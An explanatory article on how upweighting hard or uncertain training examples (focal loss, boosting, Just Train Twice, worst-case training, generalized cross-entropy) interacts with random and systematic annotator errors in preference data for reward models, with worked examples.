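# Upweighting hard or uncertain examples when annotators err systematically

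## What is a preference label, and in what ways can it be wrong?

Upweighting means giving some training examples more influence on a machine-learning model than others. Many schemes favour examples that the model gets wrong or is unsure about, on the grounds that it has little left to learn from the rest, but this assumes the labels are right. Developers train chatbots partly on preference labels, each recording which of two responses a person judged better. People sometimes misjudge responses at random and sometimes make the same mistakes as other annotators.

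In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) gave 40 general questions to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and told it to write some good answers and some deliberately flawed ones. One question was how best to deal with stress. A correct answer recommended regular exercise, a healthy diet, enough sleep and the support of friends or family. An answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix and a mixture of flute-playing and yoga called Floga. Each type of answer had a version of about 50 words and another of about 100.

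Crowd workers choosing between a short correct answer and a long one full of major errors are more likely to pick the long one. On the Elo scale, which chess federations use to rate players, their votes across all the questions put the long, badly wrong answers at 1025 and the short correct ones at 970. A gap of that size implies that the wrong answer wins about 58% of the time. A panel of 20 annotators with master's degrees reversed the order, putting the long wrong answers at 892 and the short correct ones at 1029, though they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. Wu and Aji attribute the difference to fact-checking, which the crowd workers mostly did not do.

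### From a label to a reward

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a recorded label saying which one the annotator preferred. Developers commonly use a large set of such pairs to train a reward model, a model that scores responses, and then adjust the chatbot so that its responses score higher. The bridge from choices to scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, also take as their starting point. It assumes that every response to a prompt has a reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference:

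P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give 50%. A lead of 2 gives 88%.

Training looks for rewards that make the recorded labels probable. Write p for the label probability, the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The logistic loss on a pair is then

loss = −log p = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the chosen response 2 points below, p, the probability the model gives the label, drops to 0.12 and the loss rises to 2.13. A pair with a low p is a hard example, meaning that the model scores the rejected response higher. An uncertain example is one where the model's prediction is near 50/50, regardless of the label. Whether a pair is hard or uncertain depends on the model as much as on the pair, and can change during training.

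Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and applies the same loss to the language model. The reward of a response becomes a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under a frozen reference copy.

Both methods learn about quality only from the labels. If the crowd worker picks the answer about ten cups of coffee, the loss raises that answer's score.

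### Three kinds of wrong label

A random flip is a wrong label that occurs regardless of the pair's content, for example when an annotator means to click the left-hand response and hits the right-hand one. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random. Half of random answers are right by luck, so the flip rate is 5%, no matter how obvious the right answer is.

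Other mistakes cluster on close calls. Someone choosing between two competent summaries of the same article may pick the slightly worse one almost half the time; someone choosing between a summary and a page of gibberish hardly ever will. The Bradley–Terry formula has this built in. With a true reward gap of 0.2 the better response loses 45% of comparisons, and with a gap of 3 it loses 5%. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that simulates human teachers, keeps the two sources of error apart, with one constant for how closely choices track the reward gap and a separate fixed probability of a plain mistake. Real preference data seem to contain plenty of the close-call kind: *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes noise that typically varies from example to example, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. (Whether the losing side of a near-tie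 deserves the word "error" at all is debatable.)

Systematic errors are wrong labels that follow a rule many annotators share. One such rule is to choose the longer response, as in the stress answers. Another is to choose the response that agrees with the user. When a model agrees with users in this way, it is usually called sycophancy. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a question about the health benefits of regular exercise. One response says that exercise has several benefits and points to research. The other begins by telling the user how right they are to ask, then calls the question insightful. An annotator who prefers the second response for its warmth has judged the flattery rather than the answer.

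Surveys of label noise usually divide it differently. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) separates instance-independent noise, which doesn't depend on an example's features once its true class is known, from instance-dependent noise, which does. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (Li and Zhu, 2024) uses the same division and counts noise concentrated near a decision boundary, where a classifier switches from one answer to another, as instance-dependent. This scheme classes both close calls and systematic errors as instance-dependent, which is too coarse for preference data because the two behave quite differently as a dataset grows.

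### Why more data cures some errors and not others

Suppose that careful annotators would prefer response A to response B 80% of the time, and that 10% of labels then flip at random. The recorded share for A falls to 74%: nine-tenths of 80%, plus a tenth of the other 20%. In general, flips at a rate ε turn a true share q into

½ + (1 − 2ε)(q − ½)

Random flips pull every preference towards 50/50, but don't reverse any of them unless ε is above one half. In the example, the fitted reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05, but A still has the higher reward. As more labels are collected, the estimate settles around 74%, so with enough labels the order is right. When people say that random flips "cancel", they are being a little loose, because the flips preserve the ranking but weaken the preference.

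Even the strength of a preference can be recovered if the flip rate ε is known. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of the DPO loss that subtracts the expected contribution of the flipped labels and divides the result by 1 − 2ε. The divisor is zero at ε = ½ because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information. Close calls are also harmless under the Bradley–Terry model, because the better response always gets more than half of the votes. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, under stated conditions, a model that matches noisy annotations closely enough also recovers the order of the true rewards with high probability.

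Collecting more labels does not remove the bias from a habit that many annotators share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) is about annotators under psychological strain, but its arithmetic applies to any habit that pushes many people the same way. If a fraction f of the labels comes from conditions that move the probability of a choice by δ, the recorded share moves by f × δ. For example, if f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, a pair that should split 50/50 splits 53/47, and a reward model that fits this split exactly gives the favoured response an extra 0.12 of reward. These figures are illustrative; the paper proposes a framework for an audit and reports no measured shift.

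More data averages out random label flips but makes a systematic error easier to learn. With 100 labels, the sampling error is about 5 points, which is too large to tell 53% from 50%. With 10,000 labels, it is half a point, and the model can learn the annotators' habit with some confidence.

Training the chatbot against the reward model can then enlarge the error. Developers normally add a penalty, with strength λ, for drifting away from the original model. At the ideal optimum that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyse, an extra reward of Δr multiplies the odds of the favoured response by e^(Δr/λ). If λ is 0.1, an extra reward of 0.12 more than triples the odds.

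A uniform shift of 3 points is also a mild case, since annotators' real habits may be strong in one part of the data and harmless elsewhere. Suppose 100 of 1,000 preference pairs have wrong labels. If the errors are scattered at random, about 90% of the labels are right for any kind of pair. If all the errors fall among 140 pairs where the shorter response is better, 71% of the labels for those pairs are wrong, though the overall error rate is still 10%. A model that fits this second dataset well will rank the worse response higher in pairs of that kind, and training on more labels from the same annotators would only reinforce the error.

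Annotators' quirks distort the pooled labels when annotators share them. If one annotator loves bullet points and another hates them, their quirks largely offset each other.

### Bias-aligned and bias-conflicting pairs

Once a suspect rule is on the table, it sorts the pairs into two groups. A bias-aligned pair is one whose recorded label agrees with the rule; for length, the longer response won. A bias-conflicting pair is one whose recorded label goes against it, so the shorter response won. Neither term implies that the label is wrong. Annotators with a weakness for length will still be right whenever the longer response happens to be better, which leaves four combinations:

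| | Correct label | Mistaken label |
|---|---|---|
| **Bias-aligned** (longer response won) | The longer response was better | The shorter response was better, as with the stress answers |
| **Bias-conflicting** (shorter response won) | The shorter response was better | The longer response was better, but the annotator misclicked, say |

The habit produces only the mistakes in the top row. Mistakes in the bottom row have some other cause, such as a slip, a close call or an annotator with the opposite taste. The correct labels in the bottom row are the valuable ones for training a reward model not to favor length, because in those cases the shorter response was better and the annotator chose it.

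Counting words is enough to find a pair's row, but finding its column, which depends on whether the label is correct, takes knowledge that the dataset does not contain. *BiasReducer* (2026), for instance, builds a test set of 1,000 pairs from human votes on chatbot answers, keeping cases where the losing response was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and used at least as much formatting. All 1,000 pairs are bias-conflicting, but the word counts don't show how many of the votes were correct.

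The terms "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting" come from image classification, where their meanings are slightly different. *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (Ahn and Yun, 2022) uses the example of camels, which are mostly photographed in the desert. It sorts images by their true class, so a camel in the desert is bias-aligned even if someone has labelled it a horse. If we sort by the recorded label instead, the same image is bias-conflicting, because the desert is associated with camels rather than horses. Mislabelled images that are bias-aligned under one convention are therefore bias-conflicting under the other. Sorting by the recorded label suits preference data better, since that is often the only label available.

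### When the longer answer is better

A preference for longer answers is not a mistake in itself, since a fuller explanation is often more useful and some users ask for one. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a way to remove length bias, acknowledges that the true correlation between length and preference may not be zero.

Length bias can be hard to separate from real differences in quality, even when the annotators are experts. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers compare pieces of legal work that a language model had written to three standards of quality. The lawyers chose the piece written to the higher standard 66.9% of the time. Better work also tended to be longer, so the researchers regenerated the weaker piece in 300 comparisons to reverse which one was longer, and asked returning annotators to judge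 again. Assuming that extra length helps a good piece as much as brevity hurts it, about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Legal quality often depends on covering edge cases, which takes words, and Yang and colleagues decline to call the whole effect a bias.

Medical comparisons raise a similar difficulty. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians chose between two answers and scored each for accuracy. The answers they chose tended to be longer. They chose the answer they had scored as less accurate in only 2.1% of about 5,000 comparisons. In about another 37%, the two accuracy scores were equal, so something other than these scores decided the choice. Choosing the longer answer in those cases may be a bias or a reasonable way to break a tie.

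Treating every length effect as an error can also make reward models less accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which two techniques for removing length preference from reward models lowered the models' overall accuracy and more than doubled their failures on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) sets a more sensible standard, which requires only that length make no difference once correctness is fixed. It tests this with school mathematics problems, where a correct solution can be 170 words long or 480. Several recent reward models failed by penalising the longer solutions, so a systematic error about length can favour either short or long responses.

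By the same standard, a label is wrong because of length if the annotator chose the worse response because it was longer, and would have chosen differently with the padding cut. The crowd worker who picks the answer about ten cups of coffee for its extra 50 words is making this mistake, but a clinician who picks the fuller of two equally accurate answers may not be.

Suppose a training method gives extra weight to the pairs a model gets wrong or is unsure about, and the labels reflect a habit that many annotators share. Does the extra weight teach the model more of the habit or less of it, and would the answer differ if the same number of mistakes were random?

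## How do reweighting schemes decide which examples count for more?

Ordinary training with the logistic loss already gives more weight to hard examples, and the methods below mostly strengthen or reverse that tendency.

### The weight inside the logistic loss

Write m for the margin, the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one, so that p = σ(m). Training adjusts the model in small steps that lower the loss. The push that a pair contributes to each step is proportional to the slope of its loss against m:

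d(−log p)/dm = −(1 − p)

The minus sign means that a larger margin lowers the loss. The size of the slope, 1 − p, is the pair's gradient weight. This weight is 0.1 when the model gives the recorded label a probability of 90%, and nine times as large, 0.9, when the probability is 10%.

DPO has the same weight, 1 − p, which Rafailov and colleagues write as σ(rejected reward − chosen reward). They found that removing it could make the language model degenerate. Ou and Zhang (2023), in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, show that most classification losses split the same way, into a direction that always increases the margin for the recorded label and a weight that depends on p. Since these losses share the same direction, they can be compared by their weights alone.

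The weight also decides where the model stops. Take again the 140 pairs in which the shorter response was better but 100 labels favoured the longer one. Suppose the model can't tell these pairs apart, so it gives the longer response the same probability s in all of them, and call such a group of pairs a region. The 100 labels for the longer response each push s up with a weight of 1 − s, and the other 40 each push it down with a weight of s. The pushes balance when

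100(1 − s) = 40s

This gives s = 71%, which is the share of labels that favor the longer response. As the model agrees more with the majority, each majority label loses weight and each minority label gains it, until the two sides have equal total weight. A scheme that changes the weights can move this balance point.

### Focal loss

A program that scans a photograph for objects may have to classify about 100,000 candidate locations, nearly all of them empty background. It soon gets most of these right, but their small losses add up and can drown out the few locations that contain something. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, dealt with this by multiplying the logistic loss by a factor that shrinks as p rises:

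focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ log p

"Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection" multiplies each example's ordinary loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives to the labelled class, so examples with a low p count for more relative to the rest. Setting γ to 0 gives back the ordinary loss. γ = 2 worked best in the paper's experiments, and at that setting an example with p = 0.9 has a hundredth of its former loss. On COCO, a standard test of object detection, average precision rose from 31.1 to 34.0.

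To find the gradient weight, differentiate the focal loss with respect to p, which gives γ(1 − p)^(γ−1) log p − (1 − p)^γ / p. Then multiply by p(1 − p), the rate at which p changes with m. The result is

−(1 − p)^γ [(1 − p) − γp log p]

and its size is the weight:

| Label probability p | Logistic loss | Focal loss, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (hard) | 0.9 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 (uncertain) | 0.5 | 0.30 |
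| 0.9 (easy) | 0.1 | 0.003 |

Most of the change comes from the easy example, which loses about 97% of its weight, while the hard example gains little. The hard example now counts for about 380 times as much as the easy one, up from 9 times.

(The term with the logarithm appears because the factor itself depends on p. A developer who computes (1 − p)² first and then treats it as a fixed multiplier gets a weight of (1 − p)³ instead, which is 0.73 at p = 0.1 and 0.001 at p = 0.9.)

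In the 140-pair region, focal loss with γ = 2 moves the balance point from 71% to about 58%, so the majority label is still favored, but by less. At that point, each of the 40 minority labels weighs 2.5 times as much as a majority label.

### Boosting, hard example mining and worst-case training

The idea of concentrating on mistakes is much older than focal loss. Freund and Schapire (1999), in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, present boosting as a general way to make any learning algorithm more accurate, by combining many simple classifiers that each do a little better than guessing. Their algorithm, AdaBoost, works as follows:

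1. Give every training example the same weight.
2. Train a simple classifier and add up the weights of the examples it gets wrong. Call the total ε.
3. Multiply the weight of each wrong example by e^α and the weight of each right one by e^(−α), where α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε). Rescale so that the weights add up to 1.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new weights. After the last round, let all the classifiers vote, each with its own α as its voting weight.

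If the first classifier gets 20% of the examples wrong, α is 0.69, so the weights of the misclassified examples double and the others halve. After rescaling, the misclassified examples hold half of the total weight, as they would for any value of ε. If the error rate stays at 20%, an example that is misclassified in every round gains a factor of 4 per round over one that is always classified correctly, and after five rounds it weighs about a thousand times as much. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the hard examples can end up with all the weight. The logistic weight can't keep growing in this way because it levels off at 1, however badly the model misses.

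Since at least the mid-1990s, researchers have improved object detectors by collecting their false alarms and training on those. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, adapted this to neural networks, which learn in small steps and can't easily stop to search a whole dataset for mistakes. Their method takes two images at a time, with about 4,000 candidate boxes between them. It computes the loss on every box and discards any box that mostly overlaps one with a higher loss. It then trains the network on the 128 remaining boxes with the highest loss. Every other box has a weight of zero for that step, but it may be selected later, because the loss on a neglected kind of box will rise. Like focal loss, the method aims to stop the enormous number of easy background examples from dominating training.

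Worst-case training is meant for cases where a model does well on average but badly on some small part of the population. Often nobody has recorded who belongs to which part. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) studies a remedy based on conditional value at risk (CVaR), a risk measure from finance. The developer picks a fraction α (unrelated to the α in boosting), and training minimises the average loss over the α of the examples with the highest losses. Formally, an imagined adversary assigns weights that add up to 1 to make the weighted loss as large as possible, but can give no example more than 1/(αN), where N is the number of examples. With 1,000 examples and α = 0.1, the adversary puts 1/100 on each of the 100 examples with the highest losses and nothing on the other 900.

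Minimizing the average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest losses protects unknown groups, because any group that makes up at least α of the data has an average loss no higher than the average over that fraction. Levy and colleagues apply this rule within small random batches, so each step uses only the highest losses in its batch. This is very close to hard example mining, although hard example mining was motivated by efficiency rather than concern for neglected groups.

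A high loss may also come from a wrong label. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023), a paper that modifies worst-case training, argues that the worst α fraction of the data, which CVaR upweights, may be a "contrived" group whose members have nothing in common except that someone mislabelled them. It therefore lets the adversary upweight only groups with a simple description within each class, such as birds photographed against water. The adversary can't single out randomly scattered mistakes, because they have no such description, but it can still single out systematic ones, such as labels that wrongly favour the longer response.

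### Just Train Twice

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) sets its weights once, whereas the methods so far recompute theirs during training. It is meant to stop classifiers from relying on a shortcut that works for most of the training data but fails for a minority. One of the paper's datasets, Waterbirds, shows birds pasted onto backgrounds, with 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. A classifier can score well on it by using the background.

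The first stage trains an ordinary classifier for a limited time and lists the training examples it gets wrong. The time is limited because a classifier that trains for long enough may memorise every example and leave the list empty. The second stage trains a new classifier on the same data, with each listed example repeated λ times. The best value of λ was 100 on Waterbirds, 50 on a dataset of celebrity faces and 6 on two text datasets.

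Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images but 19.1% of the list, and the list includes 87.5% of them. These figures imply that the list covers about 5.5% of the data and, once its images are repeated, supplies about 85% of what the second classifier trains on. Accuracy on the lowest-scoring group rose from 72.6% to 86.7%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3%.

The particular images on the first classifier's list hardly matter. When Liu and colleagues swapped each one for a random image of the same bird type and background, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The list is a rough guide to which kinds of image the shortcut fails on.

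When the examples are chosen matters more. In a variant that recomputed the list of upweighted examples from the second classifier's errors every 10 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data), worst-group accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when it was recomputed every 50 epochs. CVaR training, which picks its worst examples again at each step, reached 75.9%. As a classifier improves, its mistakes change and may no longer be the ones that the shortcut caused.

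The method also requires knowing what the shortcut is. Liu and colleagues chose λ and the length of the first stage by checking worst-group accuracy on held-out images with known backgrounds. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped to 62.5%.

Repeating misclassified examples can turn a minority label into the majority, which focal loss can't do. Suppose a first reward model settles at 71% for the longer response in the region of 140 pairs. It gets all 40 of the pairs labelled for the shorter response wrong, so the second stage repeats them. With λ = 6, there are now 240 labels for the shorter response and 100 for the longer, and the second model settles at 29%. This is an improvement here because those 40 labels were correct, but the model would shift just as far if they were slips.

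### Signals that ignore the recorded label

An example's loss, its p and whether it is on the list of errors all depend on the recorded label. A hard example would have been easy if the annotator had chosen the other response in the pair. Other signals depend only on the prompt, the two responses and the model's predictions, so they are the same whichever label the annotator recorded.

The simplest is entropy, which measures how undecided a prediction is. If the model gives the longer response a probability of s, the entropy is

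−s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s)

It is 0.69 at 50/50 and 0.33 at 90/10, and swapping s with 1 − s changes nothing.

Another signal is disagreement among an ensemble, which is a set of models trained on the same task from different random starts or on different samples of the data. Disagreement can be low even when entropy is high. For example, if five reward models all predict 50%, their entropy is at its maximum but they agree perfectly. If some predict 95% and others 5%, there are probably too few labels to determine the answer, and more might help. In a region with plenty of labels split 71/29, all five models should predict about 71%, so their disagreement fades while the entropy stays at 0.60, not far below its maximum.

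A weight based on either signal is the same for every pair in a region, because the model makes the same prediction for all of them. Call it w and multiply each pair's logistic loss by it. The balance in the region of 140 pairs becomes

100w(1 − s) = 40ws

and w cancels. The answer is still 71%, whether w is 0.1 or 10. A label-free signal can't favour the 40 labels over the 100 or the other way round.

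Reweighting can change how much a whole region counts relative to the rest of the data. Because one model has to serve every region, what it learns in one spreads to others. If training gives triple weight to a region where 71% of the labels favour the longer response, the model may also favour length more strongly in pairs elsewhere. If the heavily weighted region has mostly correct labels, what the model learns from them spreads in the same way.

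Decoupling, an example from image classification, trains two networks and updates them only on images where their predictions differ. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) object in *Co-teaching* that wrong labels are spread across the whole space of images, so the images on which the networks disagree include their share of wrong labels. In their tests on handwritten digits, when they changed 45% of the labels to one particular wrong class for each digit, Decoupling reached 58.0% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for ordinary training. When they spread wrong labels evenly over the classes at a rate of 50%, it reached 81.2%, compared with 66.1%. Choosing which images to train on can evidently help even when it doesn't change the proportion of wrong labels, though not reliably.

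### Trusting the easy examples instead

Boosting and related methods treat a high loss as a sign that the model still has something to learn, while researchers who work on mistaken labels often take it as a sign that the label is wrong. Lin and colleagues acknowledged this conflict, writing that focal loss "performs the opposite role of a robust loss".

The most direct scheme is small-loss selection, which trains only on examples where the model's loss is already low. Han and colleagues' method, Co-teaching, trains two networks together. In each batch, each network selects the examples with the lowest losses, and the other network trains only on those. This exchange is meant to stop a network from reinforcing its own selection errors. The networks keep the whole batch at first, then discard a growing share over the first ten epochs, until that share equals the estimated rate of wrong labels.

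This schedule relies on neural networks' tendency to learn clean, easy patterns first and memorise wrong labels later, which makes a high loss early in training a fair sign of a wrong label. On the digits with 45% wrong labels, Co-teaching reached 87.6% accuracy. However, Han and colleagues note that if more than half of the examples in a class carry the same wrong label, no method can learn the right answer without some further assumption.

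Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, get a similar effect from the loss itself. They observe that the logistic loss gives more weight to difficult examples, which is useful with clean labels but can make a network fit wrong labels. Mean absolute error, a known alternative, amounts to a loss of 1 − p for a single label, where p is the probability the network assigns to that label. Its gradient weight is p(1 − p), so an example at p = 0.1 counts for no more than one at p = 0.9. This loss resists random mistakes well but can be very slow to train. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, it peaked at 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 epochs, while the logistic loss had passed 39% after seven.

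Ou and Zhang attribute the slowness to the network's initial predictions. With 100 classes, an untrained network gives the right class a probability p of about 1%, so the weight p(1 − p) is close to zero. A preference pair has only two possible labels, so p usually starts near 0.5, where the weight is highest, and the problem should be much milder.

Generalized cross-entropy is a compromise between the two losses:

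loss = (1 − p^k)/k, with k between 0 and 1

The generalized cross-entropy loss is (1 − p^k)/k, where p is the probability the model gives to the labelled class. It approaches the logistic loss as k approaches 0 and becomes mean absolute error at k = 1. Its gradient weight is p^k(1 − p). With k = 0.7, which Zhang and Sabuncu used, the weight is 0.18 at p = 0.1, 0.31 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.9. Compared with the logistic loss, this cuts the weight of the hard example (p = 0.1) by four-fifths and barely changes the weight of the easy one (p = 0.9).

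The same balancing calculation as before shows where each loss takes the region of 140 pairs, assuming that the model trains to the end and is free to fit the region on its own:

| Loss | Gradient weight | Final probability for the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | (1 − p)²[(1 − p) − 2p log p] | 58% |
| Logistic loss | 1 − p | 71% |
| Logistic loss with any label-free weight w | w(1 − p) | 71% |
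| Generalized cross-entropy, k = 0.7 | p^0.7(1 − p) | 95% |
| Mean absolute error | p(1 − p) | approaches 100% |

Losses that give easy examples more weight push the model's predictions in a region towards whichever label is more common there. A developer wants this if the wrong labels are random and in the minority. Zhang and Sabuncu's guarantees make a similar assumption, that mistakes don't depend on an example's content once its true class is known. In these 140 pairs the more common label is the wrong one, and the model ends up far more confident in it than the annotators were.

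Zhang and Sabuncu also tried a stricter version that ignores any example whose p is below a threshold of 0.5. With two possible labels, those are the examples that the model gets wrong. Just Train Twice would instead repeat them 6 or 100 times. Learning from Failure, a 2020 method with a similar goal to Just Train Twice, uses generalized cross-entropy to make its first model more dependent on easy patterns, so that its mistakes stand out.

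Both approaches have been used in preference training. For example, *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the DPO loss by p^γ to favour pairs the model already ranks correctly, and compares this with a version that favours pairs the model ranks incorrectly.

Other schemes learn the rule from data. Ghosh and Lan (2021), in *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting under Label Noise?*, describe Meta-Weight-Net, which uses a small extra network to turn an example's loss into a weight. At each step, the main model makes a trial update with the current weights. The method then measures the updated model's loss on a small trusted set of examples, whose labels are believed to be right, and adjusts the extra network to reduce that loss. The main model makes its real update only after this adjustment. Training examples gain weight if they push the model in the same direction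 as the trusted set does.

When some of the training labels are wrong, the learned weight mostly falls as the loss rises, which agrees with the small-loss approach. Ghosh and Lan prove that even the trusted set can contain errors, as long as they are spread evenly over the classes and the method uses mean absolute error to check the trial update. But the extra network takes in only an example's loss, so it always gives the same weight to a rare correct label and a mistaken one with the same loss.

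## What happens when hard examples are upweighted and labels are flipped at random?

Randomly flipped labels mostly show up as hard examples, because a model that has learned the general pattern gives the wrong label a low probability. Suppose response A is better in 100 similar pairs, but random mistakes have flipped 10 of the labels. A model trained with the logistic loss settles at 90% for A. Each of the 90 correct labels then has a gradient weight of 0.1 and each of the 10 flipped labels has a weight of 0.9, so the flipped labels account for half of the total weight.

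Schemes that favour hard examples give flipped labels more influence. Focal loss with γ = 2 settles at about 69% for A, which is less confident but still ranks A above B. Just Train Twice can do more damage. Its first model's predictions don't match the 10 flipped labels, so its second stage repeats those pairs λ times. With λ = 6 there are 60 flipped labels against 90 correct ones, and the second model settles at 60% for A. With λ = 50 there are 500 against 90, and the second model ranks B above A. If ε is the flip rate, the order reverses once λ exceeds (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 when 10% of labels are flipped and 49 when 2% are.

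Worst-case training has a similar threshold. If it trains on the fraction α of examples with the highest losses, and every flipped label has a higher loss than every correct one, then a flip rate of ε makes ε/α of the selected labels wrong. With α = 0.1, a flip rate of 5% makes half of them wrong.

These calculations assume that the model can't tell the 100 pairs apart. A large neural network usually can, so it may memorise each flipped pair by some incidental detail and keep most of its general preference for A. The harm from upweighting therefore depends on how flexible the model is, which was also the central issue in an old dispute about boosting.

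### A worst case for convex losses

By the late 1990s, researchers had noticed that AdaBoost often did badly on noisy data. The usual explanation was that its weights grow exponentially, which puts too much weight on mislabelled examples. Later boosting algorithms used gentler losses, partly to fix this. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that a gentler loss is not enough. For any flip rate between zero and one half, and any loss in a broad class, they construct a tiny dataset that boosting learns perfectly from clean labels, but on which it misclassifies half of the examples when labels are randomly flipped at that rate.

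The theorem makes two main assumptions. The first is that the loss is a smooth, convex function of the margin that never rises as the margin grows and approaches zero for large margins. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) lists the losses this covers, including AdaBoost's exponential loss and the logistic loss. Focal loss narrowly fails the convexity condition, because with γ = 2 its gradient weight peaks at about 1.13 near p = 0.06 and then falls towards 1 as p approaches 0. That seems unlikely to protect it from the same problem. The second assumption is that the classifier is linear, meaning that it computes a weighted sum of fixed features.

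Long and Servedio's dataset has four examples, each with two features, x₁ and x₂, and all four have the same correct label, "positive". Here is a version with 10% flips and the logistic loss, for which the best linear score works out at 2.45x₁ + 9.27x₂:

| Example (x₁, x₂) | Copies | Score | Probability given to the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2.45 | 92% |
| (0.02, 0.10) | 1 | 0.98 | 73% |
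| (0.02, −0.02) | 2 | −0.14 | 47% |

The rule "positive if x₁ is above zero" classifies all four examples correctly, but training doesn't produce it. To give the three small examples a score of 2 from x₁ alone, the weight on x₁ would have to be 100, and every flipped copy of (1, 0) would then have a loss of 100. Training keeps the weight on x₁ low to avoid that loss and uses x₂ to classify the small examples. The example at (0.02, 0.10) pulls the weight on x₂ up more strongly than the two copies of (0.02, −0.02) pull it down, so the classifier gets both copies wrong.

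Stopping early doesn't help, and neither does capping the total size of the weights. Long and Servedio show that the error rate can still be arbitrarily close to one half with such a cap. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) tests LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss, on a larger problem of the same kind. After 100 rounds, mislabelled copies of the easiest examples had weights close to the maximum of 1, while the examples that the classifier had sacrificed each had a small weight.

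Many later papers cited the theorem as proof that noise makes convex losses fail in general. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, argue that the linear classifier causes the failure. On Long and Servedio's data, their boosting algorithm, which works with several kinds of model, can fail just as badly when it learns a linear classifier, but when it learns a decision tree it finds the best possible prediction at any flip rate below one half. A tree can give each of the four examples its own probability of 90%, so fitting one doesn't worsen the fit to another. Long and Servedio had similarly noted that their proof relies on linear models having to choose between many errors with small losses and a few with large losses.

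A reward model is usually a language model with a linear layer on top, and training normally adjusts all of its weights, whereas the classifier in the theorem has only two. The theorem is therefore more useful as a warning about models that are too rigid for their data than as a prediction about reward models.

### One noisy group can take all the weight

Group-DRO is a form of worst-case training used when each training example's group is known. At each step, it trains on the group with the highest average loss. This can work very well when labels are clean. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* reports that Group-DRO reached 91.1% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, compared with 71.0% for ordinary training.

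Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, tested upweighting hard examples when some labels in one group were flipped at random. They generated points with two features and labelled each by whether the features added up to more than zero. Two groups had 450 training points each and a third had 100. All three followed the same labelling rule, but the researchers flipped 20% of the training labels in one of the large groups. They then trained a linear classifier for 400 epochs.

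Group-DRO trained only on the noisy group because that group had the highest loss throughout, although it contained no information that the others lacked. A classifier that gives the right label a probability of 80% everywhere has an average loss of 0.50 on the noisy group and 0.22 on the clean ones. The noisy group's loss can't fall much below 0.50 unless the classifier memorises the flips, which a linear classifier with two features can't do. The 550 clean points went unused, including the small group, which is the kind that Group-DRO is designed to protect.

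On test data with clean labels, the worst group's loss averaged 0.35 over six runs. Piratla and colleagues' own method, which favours the group whose training most reduces the average loss across all groups, reached 0.25, and its results varied much less between runs. They report the same trend for a deep network trained on images of handwritten digits.

Knowing the groups therefore doesn't protect against random flips if some groups have more of them. A developer who grouped preference pairs by annotator and trained on the worst group would probably concentrate on the most careless annotator.

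### Upweighting only groups with a simple description

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* tries to avoid this by limiting what the imagined adversary can single out. The adversary is a small network or a single linear layer that takes in the classifier's internal features for an image, along with the image's label, and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. A penalty on the adversary's complexity stops it from picking out images one by one.

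With clean labels, the constrained method's penalty makes little difference compared with Just Train Twice. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.3% for the constrained method and 86.6% for Just Train Twice. On CelebA, where the task is to detect blond hair and the shortcut is gender, the accuracies were 80.9% and 81.3%, respectively. The researchers then flipped training labels at random, at several rates. With these noisy labels, the constrained method did significantly better than Just Train Twice on both datasets, and also better than CVaR training.

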